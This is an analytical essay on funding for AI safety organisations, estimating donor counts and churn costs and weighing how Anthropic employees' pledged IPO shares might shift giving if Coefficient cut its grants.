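Some donors leave every year, and replacing them costs money. Let *B* be the budget, *g* the average yearly gift, *q* the fraction of donors who leave each year, and *k* the cost of recruiting a replacement. A group with *N* donors spends *qNk* a year on replacements, so it needs *N* = *B*/(*g* − *qk*) donors to have *B* left for its work. The table applies this formula to a $1 million budget, using assumed loss rates and recruiting costs.

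| Average yearly gift | Donors lost each year | Cost per recruit | Donors needed | New donors each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 20% | $300 | 1,852 | 370 |
| $600 | 50% | $300 | 2,222 | 1,111 |
| $600 | 50% | $600 | 3,333 | 1,667 |
| $5,150 | 20% | $300 | 196 | 39 |
| $5,150 | 50% | $600 | 206 | 103 |

Losing donors can ruin a group that relies on donations of $50 a month, though it hardly matters to one whose supporters give thousands of dollars. If half the smaller donors leave each year and each replacement costs $1,200 to recruit, the group spends everything it raises on recruitment. A group starting from nothing would also have to spend about $667,000 to recruit the 2,222 donors in the table's second row, which a group close to bankruptcy can't do.

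MIRI's experience suggests that many donors stop giving when a group stops asking. After MIRI went six years without a fundraiser, 155 earlier donors returned, about 3 percent of the 4,872 contributors it has counted over its history. This isn't a yearly loss rate, since many of the others may have given only once, long ago.

A large audience doesn't guarantee donors. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in earlier years, and that AI 2027, whose website Lightcone built, had received more than 9 million views. Lightcone's campaign that winter still raised less than the previous one. Getting 78,000 donors from 9 million views would require one donor for every 115 views.

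### How many people give now

Lightcone's campaign in the winter of 2024–25 had 600 donors, so at least that many people have given to AI safety. If none of them gave to MIRI's campaign a year later, the two campaigns had 950 donors in total.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same method can estimate the total number of donors from the overlap between MIRI's and Lightcone's donors. If the two groups have 350 and 600 people, and *m* people are in both, the total is about 350 × 600/*m*. That suggests about 2,100 donors in all if 100 people gave to both, and about 4,200 if only 50 did.

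The method assumes that donors to one group are no more likely than other people to give to the other. They almost certainly are more likely, because many supporters of both groups read LessWrong, so the formula probably underestimates the number of donors. It also misses people who would never give to either group, such as those who support only university research.

Some people appear in several campaigns. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who won the first donor lottery, later became one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons. Richard Ngo gave his own money to Lightcone and funded Apart Research from his regranting budget. But none of the 18 larger donors whom MIRI thanked by name was a known lottery winner or a named funder in the first round of Lightcone Commons. This small sample suggests that the field's campaigns don't all depend on exactly the same few dozen people.

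A reasonable guess is that there are a few thousand small donors. If there are 3,000 and they give $3,300 a year on average, as Lightcone's 600 donors did, they supply $9.9 million a year, close to the higher estimate above. To replace Coefficient's funding, they would each have to give $133,000 a year.

### Staff of AI companies

Donations from Anthropic's staff could change these figures more than any public appeal. Some staff are typical small donors, with a few thousand dollars to give and no adviser, but many now have millions.

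Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give, and one for each that newer employees give. TechCrunch estimated that, at about $95 a share, staff had pledged $23 billion and Anthropic would add $53 billion in matching shares.

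KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports 5,300 employees, which makes this about $8.7 million per participant before the match. The average match is about 2.3 to 1, which implies that longer-serving employees made roughly 65 percent of the pledges by value. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the company had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before September 30. These would be worth about $52 billion at $95 each, so the estimate of the match is fairly solid. How much staff will give is less certain, because it depends on the share price and on whether they keep their pledges.

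Some employees could sell shares earlier. McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* reported that people who had worked at the company for at least two years could sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported plans for another sale at more than five times that valuation. In February 2026 current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in total, but Transformer reported that buyers struggled to find sellers.

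The figures so far are promises of future gifts. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the share offering (about mid-May 2027), and many employees can't give away most of their shares before the spring. Even then, much of the stock may go into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing it on.

In December 2025, Kaufman (2025) wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that the new money could run into billions. One forecast from that month predicted that Anthropic's staff would be trying to give more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. That was too low if "trying to give" means making pledges, since staff have pledged more than four times that amount, but much too high as a prediction of money that charities could spend in 2026. To supply $5 billion a year, staff would have to pay out about 6.6 percent of the pledged and matching shares annually,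 which is quite possible once they can sell.

Much of the $76 billion may go to other causes. KSL describes global poverty and wild animal welfare charities that are also preparing for these donors. If AI safety received a tenth of the money, it would get $7.6 billion, or 19 times Coefficient's 2025 grants.

Campaign filings are the clearest record of what staff have already given. By March 2026, staff had donated $401,250 to Alex Bores and three other candidates, less than a quarter of what 350 people gave MIRI in one month.

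Anthropic's ordinary employees do not control the larger sums connected with the company. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company describes these promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a fund that it owns.

Less is known about OpenAI staff, though one shareholder in the company sold an extra $200,000 in stock to donate sooner. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, so wealth from AI companies can also make advocates' work harder.

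Kaufman concluded that people who share the Anthropic donors' priorities should give sooner, before the new money funds the best opportunities. He usually gives half his income and was considering giving from savings as well. His argument makes sense for popular research charities, but it is a poor reason to hurry a gift to a group that Anthropic's staff would never support, which will probably need money just as badly in 2028.

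### Whether staff would pay for criticism of their employers

Transformer thought that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable were unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic shares, and expected more to go to groups that evaluate AI models, do alignment research or propose moderate rules. This is a journalist's prediction rather than a survey of employees, but it is plausible because people who think AI development must stop are less likely to work for an AI company.

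Employees also have a financial reason to prefer moderate groups. The pledged shares and the match gain about $800 million in value for every dollar added to the share price, and a moratorium on new models might cut the price severely, so even someone who plans to give away everything would have less to give. But a $50,000 gift to PauseAI US would hardly affect the share price, so a donor who cared only about results could ignore that effect. Loyalty to colleagues and sincere disagreement with PauseAI probably matter more.

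The gifts to Bores show that some Anthropic staff will support rules their employer must obey. But Anthropic wants regulation too, so the gifts are little evidence that staff would oppose the company. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, an advocacy group. Tristan Williams's best guess is that all direct AI safety advocacy was receiving about half that, $20 million, each year. Anthropic says the money may pay only for public education and policy work, not for elections. It also says the world should have the option to pause frontier AI development. Its staff might fund research on verifying a pause but refuse to fund protests demanding that Anthropic start one.

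The programme's design could also discourage gifts to lobbying groups. If the match covers only charities, a longer-serving employee's gift of $1 million in shares would bring a charity $4 million but a lobbying group only $1 million. The gift to the lobbying group would do more good only if each dollar did more than four times as much good there. For a newer employee, whose gift is matched at a lower rate, each dollar would have to do more than twice as much. Shares already in a donor-advised fund usually can't go to lobbying groups.

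This doesn't explain a lack of support for PauseAI US, which can receive money from donor-advised funds. Groups that want to halt AI development need only perhaps a dozen current or former Anthropic employees who agree with them and are willing to be associated with them. One percent of the pledges is $230 million before any match, enough to fund PauseAI US at its recent budget of $440,000 for more than 500 years.

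Some organisations would have to turn the money down. The evaluation group METR refuses gifts from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, currently refuses personal gifts from employees of the leading companies. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on such gifts at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI.

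Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that got 5 percent of its income from Anthropic's staff could survive losing it, but if the share were 60 percent, a harsh review might put the reviewer's own employees' jobs at risk, even if no donor complained.

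Thousands of donors may also be less independent of one another than they look. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* advises charities to earn high ratings from evaluators that AI staff already trust, including Coefficient and Longview. Employees who follow those ratings add money but little independent judgment. If Coefficient rejects a project, the donors who follow its advice may not fund it either.

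### If Coefficient halved its grants

If Coefficient halved its AI safety grants, from about $400 million a year to $200 million, the few thousand existing donors could cover about 5 percent of the shortfall by doubling their giving, which would add about $10 million. Some recipients would still do well, because some need far less than others. The table assumes that a small project loses half of a $42,000 grant, and that each larger group loses half of the 80 percent of its budget that came from Coefficient.

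| Recipient | Yearly loss | Donors giving $5,150 | Donors giving $50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | $21,000 | 5 | 35 |
| Group with a $1M budget | $400,000 | 78 | 667 |
| Group with a $10M budget | $4M | 777 | 6,667 |

The extra $10 million could rescue about 475 small projects, 25 mid-sized groups, or two of the largest. Small projects are the best prospects because a handful of people who know the researcher can save one within weeks, and one donor can save several. Manifund reports that Leo Gao made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety work, through a programme he launched the same day he asked for help designing it.

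A $1 million group could plausibly find 78 donors within a year if it already had a following, such as the users of a website or the graduates of a course. It would have more trouble if only grantmakers and other researchers had heard of it. A $10 million group would need more than twice as many donors as MIRI found, so it would have to find another rich funder or shrink.

Donors would also have to agree on which groups to save. If 100 groups each lost $400,000 and shared the $10 million equally, each would get $100,000 and might still have to lay off much of its staff. The same money could fully replace what 25 of them lost. Funding minimums like those on Manifund could help donors coordinate.

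Organisations that Coefficient already refuses to fund, such as Lightcone and PauseAI US, would lose nothing directly, but they might lose donations from others. Both depend on donors who could suddenly face appeals from dozens of well-regarded research groups. If those donors moved a third of their gifts to the research groups, both organisations would suffer a serious loss.

Other large funders could do much more than individuals, but how much would depend on why the money was cut. If Dustin Moskovitz had lost much of his fortune, he would probably cut his $29 million contribution to SFF's main round too. If he had only lost confidence in Coefficient's choices, he could send more through SFF or Lightcone Commons.

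Anthropic's staff could eventually fill the whole $200 million gap. Divided among the roughly 2,650 participants in the donation programme, that comes to about $75,000 each, of which about $23,000 would be their own shares at the average matching rate. Coefficient's grantees would have to survive until those shares could be transferred, and some couldn't accept them. Staff who rely on Coefficient's ratings would probably replace its grants if it had run out of money, but many wouldn't if it had cut them because it no longer thought the work was good.
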